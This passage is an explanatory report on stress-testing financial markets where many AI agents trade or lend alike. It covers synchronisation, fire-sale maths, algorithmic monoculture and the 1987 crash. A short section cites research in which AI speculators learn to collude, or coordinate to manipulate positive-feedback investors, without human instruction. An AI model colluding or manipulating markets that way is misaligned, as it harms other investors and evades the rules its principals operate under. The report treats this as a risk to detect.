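# Macroprudential stress tests for correlated AI agents in shared markets

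## What these stress tests are meant to find

A macroprudential stress test estimates what a severe but plausible shock would do to the financial system as a whole. Macroprudential policy aims to keep the whole system stable, unlike microprudential policy, which is concerned with the safety of single firms. Central banks already run such tests on banks and investment funds. A newer question is what happens when decisions are made by AI agents, meaning software that uses a learned model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as trades or loan decisions, with little human approval. If agents at many firms react alike to one shock, they can together crash a market or cut off credit, even when each agent behaves sensibly.

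In an invented example, ten funds each hold £100 million of one company's bonds, and an AI agent manages each fund's holding. The company issues a profit warning that lowers the true value of the bonds by 3%. Each agent judges that the bonds have become riskier and sells a fifth of its holding, £20 million. One such sale alone would push the price down by a further 0.4%, a small cost for a safer portfolio. But all ten agents sell on the same afternoon. If the effect grows in proportion, £200 million of sales pushes the price down by 4%, and the bonds end the day 7% lower even though their true value fell by only 3%.

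The extra 4% is *price impact*, how far the price moves for a given amount of net buying or selling. It is small in a liquid market, where buyers stand ready to take large amounts near the current price, and large in an illiquid one. Suppose every fund also has a loss limit, which requires it to sell another £20 million once the bonds have lost 5%. At 7% down, all ten funds have passed the limit, so they sell another £200 million and the price ends 11% below where it started. This second wave is a *fire sale*, forced selling that lowers prices and so forces others to sell. Economists call behaviour *procyclical* when it strengthens a boom or a bust instead of dampening it.

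No agent in this story malfunctioned. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) thought in November 2026 that harm could arise even where each AI system did what its owner intended. The FPC watches for risks to the whole UK financial system.

This kind of amplification can happen without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) lists recent examples caused by leverage and mechanical rebalancing. Hedge funds cutting their borrowing deepened a fall in AI-related shares after the US midterm elections and helped push up French government bond yields. In South Korea, exchange-traded funds that use borrowed money added to falls in share prices by rebalancing. AI agents might lead more firms to do the same thing, and to do it faster.

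### Testing firms one at a time, and together

A stress test has four parts, which the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES) illustrates. In the SWES, around 50 firms of different kinds reported over several rounds how they would act in the same stress. The Bank published the results in November 2024 (Bank of England, 2024).

- The *scenario* is the shock. In the SWES, geopolitical tensions flared up, and over ten business days yields on UK government bonds (gilts) rose by 1.15 percentage points, the extra yield on sterling corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, and a hedge fund defaulted.
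- The *exposures* are what firms own and owe when the shock arrives. The Bank took balance sheets as they stood on 31 October 2023.
- The *behavioural response* is what firms then do: sell assets, pledge them as collateral, borrow, or stop lending to one another.
- The *result* is the state of firms and markets afterwards. Non-bank firms had to meet about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for more collateral on loans and derivatives. The gilt market coped. The sterling corporate bond market made what the Bank called a "jump to illiquidity": sellers outran buyers, and prices had to drop quickly before trade could continue.

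A test of a single firm can have all four parts and still miss the danger, because it takes the market price as given. In the invented case, a separate test of any of the ten funds starts with a 3% fall. The fund's own sale adds 0.4%, and the total of 3.4% is well short of the 5% limit. All ten funds pass, so a supervisor might reasonably conclude that the profit warning is harmless. When the ten are tested together, the fall exceeds the limit in the first round.

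The joint test is meant to find how large a fall each firm should be tested against, which depends on how all the firms react. Without it, a supervisor could still give each firm a harsher scenario, say a fall of 11%, but wouldn't know whether 11% was the right number. In the SWES, roughly, the Bank added up what the firms said they would do after the first round, raised the shock to corporate bond spreads to match, and asked the firms to reconsider their responses.

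Two of its findings would have been hard to get any other way. The first is that many funds expected to raise cash through repo, which is short-term borrowing against bonds, while the banks they would borrow from mostly did not intend to lend more. Each plan looked sound until someone compared them. The second concerns liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which pension schemes use to match their future payments, often with borrowed money. After these funds came close to disaster in 2022, regulators told them to hold larger buffers. In the exercise, the buffers protected the funds and the gilt market. But the funds then asked their pension schemes for money to rebuild the buffers, and some schemes raised it by quickly selling corporate bonds into a market that was already short of buyers.

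The Bank of England called the exercise hypothetical and not a forecast, and different starting positions would have given different results. The exercise also relied on firms being able to describe what they would do, which is reasonable to ask of a treasurer but harder to ask of a firm that has handed the decision to a learned model.

### How an AI agent differs from a trading algorithm

Computers have traded for decades, mostly by rules that people wrote down, such as "sell if the price falls 5% below its monthly average". A person can read such a rule and work out what it will do in a crash. An AI agent's behaviour comes from training rather than written rules, so its owner learns how it reacts mainly by watching it. Some agents are *language-model agents*, whose decisions come from a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. They can process a news story or a central banker's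 speech directly, so it is impossible to list everything that could trigger a reaction.

Small changes in a trained model's input can also cause large changes in its output. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as an external member of the FPC, Hall (2024) described an experiment in which researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image-recognition network labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. He asked whether a tiny change in market prices could likewise flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A human overseer would struggle to tell whether the model had made an error or detected something real. Hall also wanted testing to be continuous, because further training can change how a model reacts and an earlier pass may no longer apply.

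In practice, firms can combine the two kinds of software, using a neural network to look for trading signals and an ordinary fixed-rule program to act on them. Hall understood this to be the current practice in 2024 and thought it less dangerous. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the FPC's April statement on AI, similarly reported that specialist trading firms and hedge funds that used neural networks mostly did so within rules-based systems with a person in the loop.

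Use has since grown, but unevenly. Business Quarter reported that, in a survey the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 46% of full-survey respondents had agents that could take actions within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Those figures cover financial firms' use of agents in general. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank that June, Breeden (2026) said that in trading, firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this "could change quickly". In November the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, so for now the tests mainly concern a market that does not yet exist.

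### Three sources of synchronisation

*Synchronisation* means many agents taking the same side of a market, or making the same credit decision, at about the same time. The FPC put it at the centre of its April 2025 statement. It worried that firms trading with more advanced AI might take increasingly similar positions and react alike under stress, which would amplify the original shock. It reasoned, as in the example of the ten funds, that a single institution may not consider how its own selling, added to everyone else's, affects the market. Synchronisation can arise in three ways, which call for different remedies.

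The tests look for agents that reach the same judgement because they share models, data or news. The Bank of England pointed to widespread use of a few open-source or vendor models or data sets, and to firms designing very similar models of their own. Hall argued that firms may converge because money flows to the best-performing trading method, and once the industry agrees on the best model setup, nobody has an incentive to fund a different one. He added that human traders differ partly because each can take in only so much information, and that these differences have protected the market. He called this an intuition. He allowed that agents trained on different data and for different time horizons might be as varied as people are, and that AI might at first make markets more diverse. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee also noted that investment managers could use AI to tailor portfolios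 to each client, which would tend to make their trades less alike.

If the bonds really are worth 3% less, the price should fall by 3%, so agreement among the agents is not a fault in itself. The problem is the further 4% fall caused by all ten agents selling. If only three had decided to sell, their £60 million of sales would have lowered the price by 1.2%, the total fall would have been 4.2%, and no fund would have reached its loss limit.

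**Common positions** are holdings that the agents already have in common, so a loss hits them together even if they think differently. If one of the ten agents disagrees with the profit warning and keeps all its bonds, the other nine sell £180 million, the price falls by 6.6%, and that agent breaches its loss limit anyway.

**Common triggers.** Rules such as loss limits make agents sell at the same price or level of volatility. Hall treated similar stop-loss practices as a separate cause of correlated behaviour, with the flash crashes of recent decades as a precedent. A trigger is often outside the AI model, in a firm's risk system or in regulation, so ten agents built on unrelated models can still share one. Spreading the triggers out reduces the total fall. If the ten limits ranged from 5% to 14% in one-point steps, the first-round fall of 7% would set off three of them, those sales would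 set off a fourth, and the cascade would stop at 8.6% instead of 11%.

The three reinforce one another. Agents that agree on which bonds are attractive will buy the same ones in quiet times and booms, so they will hold the same positions when a bust comes. A test that measured only whether agents agree on the day of the shock would miss the shared positions created by their earlier agreement.

### Collusion and outages are different problems

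Trading agents might also learn to collude. Hall cited a simulation by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which AI speculators, with no instruction to cooperate, in some settings earned profits almost as high as a full cartel's. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes newer research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Collusion depends on each agent adjusting to what the others do. The ten agents in the bond case did not do this, and any one of them would still have sold its £20 million if it alone had seen the profit warning. This difference can be used to identify collusion even when no human intended it. It also matters for enforcement, since rules against market manipulation are hard to apply when every firm has honestly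 made the same decision.

In a shared technical outage, many firms fail together because they depend on one supplier. The faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024 disrupted banking and payment services, and the Bank of England drew the same lesson about shared suppliers from Google Cloud and Microsoft outages in 2026. In this kind of failure, the agents stop making decisions. The usual remedy is a backup supplier, but that does not reduce synchronisation if the backup runs a copy of the same model. For example, hosting one model in two data centres protects against a power cut at either, but the agents running in both will still sell at the same time.

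### The same problem in lending

Credit has no minute-by-minute price to crash, but lenders can synchronise too, and the damage takes two forms.

One danger these tests are meant to find is that many lenders tighten credit together. The Bank of England described a slow version, in which large numbers of firms build on the same open-source model components or data, and a hidden error leads them all to underestimate certain risks and lend too cheaply to the wrong borrowers. Several important firms then take losses at once, and credit shrinks for everyone. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) compared this with the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 crisis. A faster version can happen without any error. Lending agents see defaults rise, and each prudently raises its bar for new loans. Sound businesses then cannot refinance, some of them default, and the next batch of data seems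 to confirm that every agent was right to be cautious. Regulators already guard against the human form of this loop by having banks hold extra capital that the FPC can release in a downturn. In November 2026, the FPC found no evidence that banks were restricting lending to defend their capital, and gross lending to UK households and businesses was 9% higher than a year before.

In the second form, lenders refuse the same applicants. Suppose three lenders each turn down 20% of applicants. All three will refuse 8 applicants in 1,000 if their decisions are unrelated, but 200 in 1,000 if they use the same model. Each lender's refusal rate is 20% either way, so an examiner who looked at the lenders separately would see no difference. Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers share one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social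 Welfare*, proved that it can make a group's decisions worse overall even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what any one member would otherwise use. Roughly, this is because lenders using different methods make different mistakes, so a good borrower wrongly refused by one may still get a loan from another.

Researchers dispute how much this happens. Some applicants deserve refusal everywhere, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) acknowledges, so a high rate of universal refusal proves little without a benchmark. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) provides one for job applications by comparing how often the same person is rejected by every firm she applies to with how often randomly chosen applicants, one per firm, would all be rejected. In its data from the screening company pymetrics, a single shared model had limited effect because very few people applied to different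 employers that used the same model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture raises the risk of shutting people out at all, though Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof.

Hiring data cannot settle the question for loans, because the answer depends on how many lenders share a model and how many of them a typical borrower approaches. The two forms also do not concern a macroprudential regulator equally. Shutting a few thousand people out of borrowing is seriously unfair but would barely affect the banking system. It becomes a stability concern when so many people or businesses are refused that their defaults or lost spending cause losses for the lenders.

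## Theory: how similar decisions become a market fall

The same mathematics applies to funds that share a loss limit and lenders that share a credit model. In both cases, how much the group's total action swings depends on how its members' decisions are related. If the decisions are unrelated, one agent's mistaken sale tends to offset another's mistaken purchase, so a larger group swings less relative to its size. If they are related, part of that relative swing remains no matter how many agents join.

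### The part that does not average out

Suppose $N$ agents each choose an amount to buy or sell. Every agent's action has variance $s^2$, which measures how widely it swings around its own average. The average correlation between two agents is $r$: 0 if their actions are unrelated, 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance of the agents' total action is the sum of $N$ individual variances, each $s^2$, plus a contribution from every ordered pair of agents, on average $rs^2$. There are $N(N-1)$ such pairs. Going from the total to the average action means dividing by $N$, which divides the variance by $N^2$:

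$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar a)=\frac{Ns^2+N(N-1)\,rs^2}{N^2}=\frac{(1-r)s^2}{N}+rs^2$$

The term $(1-r)s^2/N$ shrinks toward zero as the number of agents grows. The term $rs^2$ does not, because the number of pairs of agents grows about as fast as the $N^2$ it is divided by. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, apply this formula to trading agents built on language models and call $rs^2$ a floor. If each agent's order has a standard deviation $s$ of £10 million, the total order from 100 uncorrelated agents has a standard deviation of £100 million. With $r=0.5$, it is about £710 million.

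The choice of correlation in the formula matters a great deal. Ross and colleagues split each agent's action into a corrective part, proportional to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder. If a share trades at $100 and is worth $120, every competent agent buys, and nobody should want to prevent that. The remainder is everything else, such as reactions to a short-term trend, a cash limit or a news story. *Residual correlation* is the correlation between the agents' remainders, and the formula's $r$ and $s^2$ should describe these remainders.

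Skipping this step can make accuracy look like shared error. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which examines repeated judgements by language models, two models' judgements seemed much more correlated than the others' when all the items were pooled. The difference disappeared once the calculation treated items with different true answers separately.

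### The effective number of independent agents

The floor is easier to picture as a head count. How many unrelated agents would produce the same variability as this related group? Unrelated agents have an average action with variance $s^2/N_{\text{eff}}$, so setting that equal to the variance above and solving gives

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

With 100 agents and $r=0.5$, the denominator is $1+99\times0.5=50.5$, and the effective number is 1.98. The 100 agents therefore average out their errors about as well as two uncorrelated agents would. As $N$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so at this correlation adding agents can't raise it above 2.

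| Average correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

The row for 0.1 is perhaps the most worrying. An examiner comparing any two agents would hardly notice such a small correlation, yet it makes a thousand agents equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones.

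Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the precision and value of information from dependent sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision and value tend to be "remarkably low". *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula for this equivalent number for votes, so the formula also applies to agents that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to sell or whether to lend. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five language models with a correlation of about 0.52 were equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent ones.

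### Why one average correlation can mislead

An effective number describes variance, but a regulator cares more about the rare day when nearly everyone sells. Two markets with the same effective number can have very different risks of such a day. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) makes the same point about majority votes, where the outcome depends on how the votes are linked as well as on the effective number.

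Suppose two markets each have 100 agents, and each agent sells on 10% of days. In the first market, the agents form ten unrelated groups of ten, and each group runs a single model. In the second, all the agents copy a single common decision on one day in eleven and decide separately on other days. Both markets have an average correlation of 1/11 and an effective number of 10, but all 100 agents sell together on one day in ten billion in the first market and about one day in 110 in the second.

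The correlation may also change as the number of agents grows. Language-model agents tend to conform when they interact, so *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures the correlation separately at each team size. If ten agents had a correlation of 0.2 and a hundred had 0.4, adding the extra ninety would reduce the effective number from 3.6 to 2.5.

The correlation between agents may also jump in a crisis, and an estimate from quiet days would miss the increase. For a stress test, this is probably the worst failure of the constant-correlation assumption. Ross and colleagues divide the remainder of each action into a part shared by all agents built on the same family of models, a part shared by every agent in the market, and a part specific to the agent. Suppose these have variances of 2, 1 and 2. Two agents from different families then have a correlation of 1/5, or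 0.2. If alarming news reaches every agent and raises the market-wide variance from 1 to 6, that correlation rises to 6/10, or 0.6, and the floor for a market of many unrelated families rises sixfold.

Using different model families removes only the family piece. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, the market-wide piece was mainly another effect of common positions. The agents started with identical portfolios, so they hit their cash and inventory limits at similar times whichever model they ran.

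### From selling to a falling price

A model needs a rule for price impact to turn orders into prices. In the simplest rule, the fall in price is proportional to net selling. In the example of the ten bond funds, £50 million of sales lowered the price by 1%.

Now let the fall itself cause sales. If each 1% fall makes agents sell enough to lower the price by a further fraction $f$ of 1%, an initial fall $d$ leads to a second fall of $fd$, then a third of $f^2d$, and so on. For $f$ below 1 the total is

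$$d+fd+f^2d+\dots=\frac{d}{1-f}$$

A 2% shock grows to a total fall of 2.5% when $f=0.2$, 5% when $f=0.6$ and 20% when $f=0.9$. The total grows without limit as $f$ approaches 1, because at $f=1$ every round of selling is as large as the one before. Real prices eventually stop falling because the sellers run out of bonds, new buyers arrive or the exchange halts trading, none of which the formula includes. A value of $f$ near 1 is therefore best taken as a sign that the formula can no longer predict the size of the fall. Small errors in $f$ matter even below 1. If a supervisor knows only that $f$ lies between 0.7 and 0.9, the predicted fall from a 2% shock could be anywhere from 6.7% to 20%.

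The fraction $f$ is the amount that agents sell after a 1% fall, divided by the amount of selling that moves the price by 1%. If £50 million of selling moves the price by 1%, and each of the ten funds sells £3 million for every 1% fall, together they sell £30 million and $f=30/50=0.6$. For one fund reacting alone, $f$ is 0.06 and the 2% shock grows to a fall of only 2.13%, which is why testing the funds one at a time finds so little amplification. Diversity lowers $f$ directly. If three of the ten funds instead buy £3 million for every 1% fall, net sales drop to £12 million, $f$ drops to 0.24 and the final fall is 2.6%.

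Proportional responses are convenient to model but can mislead for at least two reasons. First, many selling rules have thresholds. The funds' loss limits triggered no sales at a fall of 4.9% but £200 million at 5%, so no single $f$ describes both a small shock and a large one. Second, each round of sales can leave fewer buyers, which raises $f$. Suppose $f$ starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.2 with each round. The successive falls are then 2%, 0.8%, 0.48%, 0.38% and 0.38%, after which they grow. Extrapolating from the first round's $f=0.4$ would have given a total fall of 3.3%. The "jump to illiquidity" that the Bank of England found in sterling corporate bonds looks more like this than like a constant multiplier. The proportional rule can also overstate the total fall, because if lower prices attract new buyers, later sales move the price less than earlier ones.

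The formula also leaves out time. Buyers have time to raise cash when sales are spread over a month but not when the same sales take ten minutes, so faster agents could raise $f$ without trying to sell any more than people do.

In Ross and colleagues' simulation, the price moves in proportion to net orders *per agent*, which assumes that the market's capacity to absorb orders grows at the same rate as the number of agents. They acknowledge that their single-asset market has stylised liquidity, and that adaptation and institutional constraints could amplify or dampen the effects in real markets.

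### When agreement steadies a market

Agents that trade alike can push a price towards the asset's true value or away from it. If the share trades at $100 but is worth $120, and the agents' average order each round raises the price by half the remaining gap, the gap shrinks from $20 to $10, then to $5. In this case, having more agents that act alike helps correct the price, because they outweigh anyone trading at random. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, replacing random traders with language-model agents brought prices closer to true value.

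An agent that judges value perfectly can still be part of an unstable market if it doesn't allow for how many others are correcting the same gap between price and value. If the agents trade so hard that the price moves by 2.5 times the gap, it jumps to $150, then drops to $75, and each error is bigger than the last. In this simple set-up, the swings grow whenever the multiple is above 2.

Agreement does more obvious harm when the agents make the same error. If they all believe the share is worth $90, they will push it to $90 and keep it there, and may then take the low price as confirmation. Ross and colleagues produced this reversal by giving every agent the same false commentary about the share's value. When enough agents read it, the market tracked true value less closely than a market of random traders.

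Funds and banks can be forced to sell without having made any error, and better forecasts don't prevent those sales. The fund whose agent disagreed with the profit warning still hit its loss limit. A bank may likewise have to sell when its *Value-at-Risk* (VaR) rises above its limit. VaR is the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period.

Useful and harmful agreement can look the same to a supervisor while they are happening. In an experiment, the experimenter sets the true value and can subtract the agents' response to it. In a live market nobody knows the true value for certain, so any estimate of residual correlation is only as accurate as the benchmark used in place of that value.

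### Runs

So far the agents have reacted to news and prices. In a run, each agent reacts to what it expects the others to do, so the correlation results from their choices.

Suppose ten investors have each put £10 million into a fund. The fund's bonds will grow by 5% if held for the year, but a hurried sale brings only 80p in the pound. Any investor can withdraw £10 million today, first come, first served. If nobody withdraws, each ends the year with £10.5 million, so waiting is better. If one investor withdraws, the fund must sell £12.5 million of bonds to pay out, and the nine who wait get £10.2 million each, so waiting is still better. But if two withdraw, the remaining eight get only £9.8 million each, less than they could have taken out today. If eight withdraw, the other two get nothing.

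An investor should therefore stay if they expect at most one other to leave, and leave if they expect two or more to. Either expectation is self-fulfilling when all the investors share it, so the fund can keep all of them or lose all of them while holding the same bonds. A rumour that carries no information about the fund can move the group from one outcome to the other, as long as each investor thinks the others will act on it.

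The same logic applies to selling in a market. A fund that expects nine others to hit their loss limits has a reason to sell before they do, even if it thinks the bonds are cheap, because it would rather sell at 3% down than at 11% down. Funds that sell early can cause the fall they expect. Early selling also makes $r$ unstable, since a small change in expectations can move the agents from unrelated decisions to identical ones, which the variance formula can't capture.

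How AI agents would act here depends on their beliefs about one another. Agents built on the same model might coordinate on staying calm as easily as on panicking. It would help if some were willing to buy when others sell. However, *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer, 2026) found that language models kept making similar choices in coordination games even when the payoffs rewarded being different, whereas people differentiated themselves.

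### One screening model for every lender

In credit, the shared decision is usually a ranking of applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a better shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse, even without a crisis or unexpected shock. In their model, two firms, such as employers choosing workers or lenders choosing borrowers, each choose one candidate from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own evaluator, who makes independent mistakes, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every user the same ranking.

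Their result requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. The firm that picks second must also do better when the firm that picks first is less accurate.

If the algorithm is exactly as accurate as the evaluators and the rival uses it, the firm that picks second prefers its own evaluator, because a copy of the rival's list leaves it with that list's second choice. When the algorithm is just accurate enough to make up for this, a firm is indifferent between the two. It then gains nothing by switching to the algorithm, but its rival's switch hurts it, because a more accurate rival takes better candidates and leaves worse ones behind. So when both firms use the algorithm, both do worse than they would with their own evaluators. If the algorithm becomes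 very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, but the two are still worse off than if both used their own evaluators.

The loss from sharing a ranking can be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan put it at about 4% in one example with three candidates, and in another with three firms the average result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that more correlated rankings can make outcomes more efficient for applicants, although inequality may grow if the correlation is higher for some groups than for others.

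In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) bound the damage in a more general version of the model, with any number of firms and sources of advice. When each firm chooses its source selfishly, the total value of the candidates chosen is at least half of the best achievable. Their main condition is, roughly, that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. They call the result reassuring, and it probably is for ordinary hiring. It is less reassuring for a credit crisis, when a shared model might violate the condition by being systematically wrong about a whole class of borrowers. They also show that the loss is unbounded if sources can violate the condition without limit.

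Hedden and Raghavan point out that if the number of loans is fixed, monoculture, where lenders share one ranking of applicants, changes who gets a loan but not how many people get one. More people are shut out only if lenders apply a fixed cut-off, approving everyone above a certain score. They think the number of loans is fixed to a first approximation, because creditors have a certain amount of money to lend. That seems fair in normal times, but in a downturn lenders can lend less. The fixed cut-off case therefore matters most for financial stability, because a shared model that lowers every applicant's score would cut credit everywhere at once.

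They also suggest recovering the lost accuracy by combining many models into one *ensemble* that everyone uses. In their hiring simulations, this beat both a single ordinary model and a set of separate ones. In a market, the ensemble may well be right more often than any of its members, but it could still do more harm than good because it turns a slight majority into unanimous orders. If 53 of 100 agents with separate models sell and 47 buy, their orders nearly cancel. If all 100 instead follow the majority verdict of those models, all 100 sell.

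Most of this theory assumes that market conditions stay fixed while the algorithms choose. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulates a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings respond to the agents' choices. The agents' agreement on the first day was as extreme as the older theory would predict, but whether it lasted depended on the market's institutions. Agents that all want the same carrier may switch to different ones once it is full or expensive. In asset markets, falling prices can instead lead to more selling.

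### When every firm diversifies in the same way

Firms can also become alike by following the good advice to diversify. Spreading investments over many assets protects each firm, but firms that all do so in the same way end up with the same portfolio. Wagner's *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* shows that diversification lowers each institution's chance of failing while making systemic crises more likely.

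Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, set out his model in formulas. Two banks each hold one asset. The assets are unrelated, any value between zero and a maximum is equally likely, and a bank fails if its portfolio falls below a threshold. With the threshold at a tenth of the maximum, their formulas give these results:

| What each bank holds | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
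|---|---|---|
| Only its own asset | 10% | 1% |
| Four-fifths its own, one-fifth the other's | 3.1% | 1.25% |
| Half of each | 2% | 2% |

When each bank holds half of each asset, the banks are identical, so if one fails, both do. Each bank is a fifth as likely to fail as at the start, but a joint failure is twice as likely. An AI agent that gave each bank sound advice about that bank's own risk would move them all towards the bottom row.

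Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a joint failure is than two separate ones. If each failure counts as one unit of damage, full diversification beats none unless a joint failure does more than 16 extra units of damage. Swapping only a fifth beats full diversification once the extra damage exceeds 3 units. It gives each bank most of the protection and adds little to the joint risk, so a regulator need not choose between full diversification and none.

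In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011), Beale, Rand and colleagues studied the same conflict with more banks and assets. They suggested that regulators could reward banks for diversifying differently from one another. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* (2012), Goodhart and Wagner complained that Basel III, the international bank rules agreed after the 2008 crisis, ignored the lack of diversity across institutions.

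Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's mathematics but object that banks and regulators commonly measure risk by VaR. If both banks diversify to the same degree, diversification no longer appears harmful when measured by the VaR of their combined position. But combining the positions lets one bank's surplus cover the other's loss, which would happen after a merger but not between separate banks. In the example, the chance that the combined position falls below the combined threshold is 2% with or without diversification, so a supervisor who watched only that number would not notice that diversification raises the chance of both banks failing from 1% to 2%.

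## The crashes of 1987 and 2010

US share prices fell 31% in four trading days in October 1987, while some of the country's largest investors were selling by similar formulas. The formulas came from *portfolio insurance*, a strategy that moves a fund from shares into cash as prices fall to keep its losses within a chosen limit. The episode resembles the hypothetical case of the ten bond funds with a common loss limit, but here investigators had records of the trades.

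### How portfolio insurance works

Suppose a pension fund has $100 million and its managers never want it to fall below $80 million. One simple version of the strategy is to hold shares worth three times the gap between the fund's value and that floor. The gap is $20 million, so the fund starts with $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If share prices drop 10%, its shares are worth $54 million, the whole fund $94 million and the gap $14 million. Three times the new gap is $42 million, so the fund sells $12 million of shares, or 22% of its holding. A fund that always kept 60% of its money in shares would instead have bought $2.4 million.

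The protection works only if the fund can sell near the price that triggered the sale. If prices drop another 5% while it is selling, the rule requires it to sell another $4.2 million, and so on. One fund alone would hardly move the market, but many shares were under portfolio insurance in 1987. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, chaired by Nicholas Brady, to investigate the crash. The task force (1988) estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, after growing more than fourfold during 1987. A typical model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall, much like the example.

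Pension managers who adopted the strategy also typically bought more shares during the boom, because they expected to be able to get out quickly. The common trigger had therefore helped to create similar positions before the crash.

Most insurers sold index futures, contracts whose price follows a share index, because this was faster and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares. The selling still reached the stock exchange through *index arbitrage*, in which traders buy either the futures or the shares, whichever is cheaper, and sell the other.

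### Five days in October 1987

On Wednesday 14 October, the US government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected, and members of Congress proposed a tax change that would make company takeovers less attractive. Share prices fell, and the insurers sold futures as their formulas required. The Task Force counted sales of $530 million on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday.

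By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10%. Portfolio insurers' models required at least $12 billion of sales by then, but the insurers had made less than $4 billion. Other traders understood the models well enough to tell that more sales were due, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. Over the weekend one client learned that its model required it to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday, though the Task Force called this an extreme example.

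On Monday 19 October 1987, almost $500 million of sell orders were waiting in the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system before trading began. From about 10:30 a.m. to 2 p.m., a single institution sold 13 baskets of shares, each worth almost $100 million. In the afternoon the order system became so slow that many arbitrageurs stopped using it, and futures prices dropped far below share prices. Potential share buyers took the low futures price as a warning and stayed away. The Dow Jones index of large companies lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes and closed down 22.6%. S&P 500 futures, which follow a broader index, fell 29%.

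Insurers sold about $5.8 billion of futures and shares that day. This was only about 14% of the total value traded, but much of the rest was ordinary business with a buyer ready on the other side. The insurers' sales are better compared with the buying power of the *specialists*, the dealers responsible for keeping trading orderly on the New York exchange, which was at most $3 billion at the start of the day. In a sample of 50 large stocks, 30% of the specialists ended the day as net sellers. The Task Force described the market's apparent depth as an "illusion of liquidity". The market could absorb the sales that any one insurer had planned, but not all the insurers' sales together.

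Few firms were involved, and three insurers sold $2.8 billion of futures on Monday. A supervisor could therefore have learned most of what mattered by asking a handful of companies how their models would respond to a 10% fall.

Several things helped to stop the fall on Tuesday. Before the market opened, the Federal Reserve promised to provide whatever cash the financial system needed. It also let its main overnight interest rate fall from 7.5% to 7.0%, according to *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 1987 Market Crash*. The Dow rose almost 200 points in the first hour. Then insurers and other traders sold heavily again, and the futures fell 27% between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then suspended futures trading, and the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The market recovered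 in the afternoon after large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares, in programmes that totalled more than $6 billion by evening.

That suspension is probably the best evidence that the insurers' selling mattered. It stopped most of them from selling for about 50 minutes, and share prices rose until they could sell again. But the rise may have had other causes, because the suspension also removed an alarming futures price from traders' screens and meant that anyone who wanted to buy the market had to buy shares.

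### Was there enough selling to explain the fall?

The Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) described the cascade of falling prices and automatic sales as perhaps the most widely held explanation of the crash. The obvious objection is that the sales seem too small, relative to the whole market, to have lowered prices by a fifth. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, argued in 1988 that these insurers had sold only about one share in every 500 on the Monday.

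Leland later co-wrote one of the best-known answers, *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990), which models a market where investors use prices to judge what shares are worth. In it, an investor who sees a sharp fall can't tell whether the sellers have bad news or are following a formula. If she suspects bad news, she lowers her own estimate and doesn't buy at the lower price.

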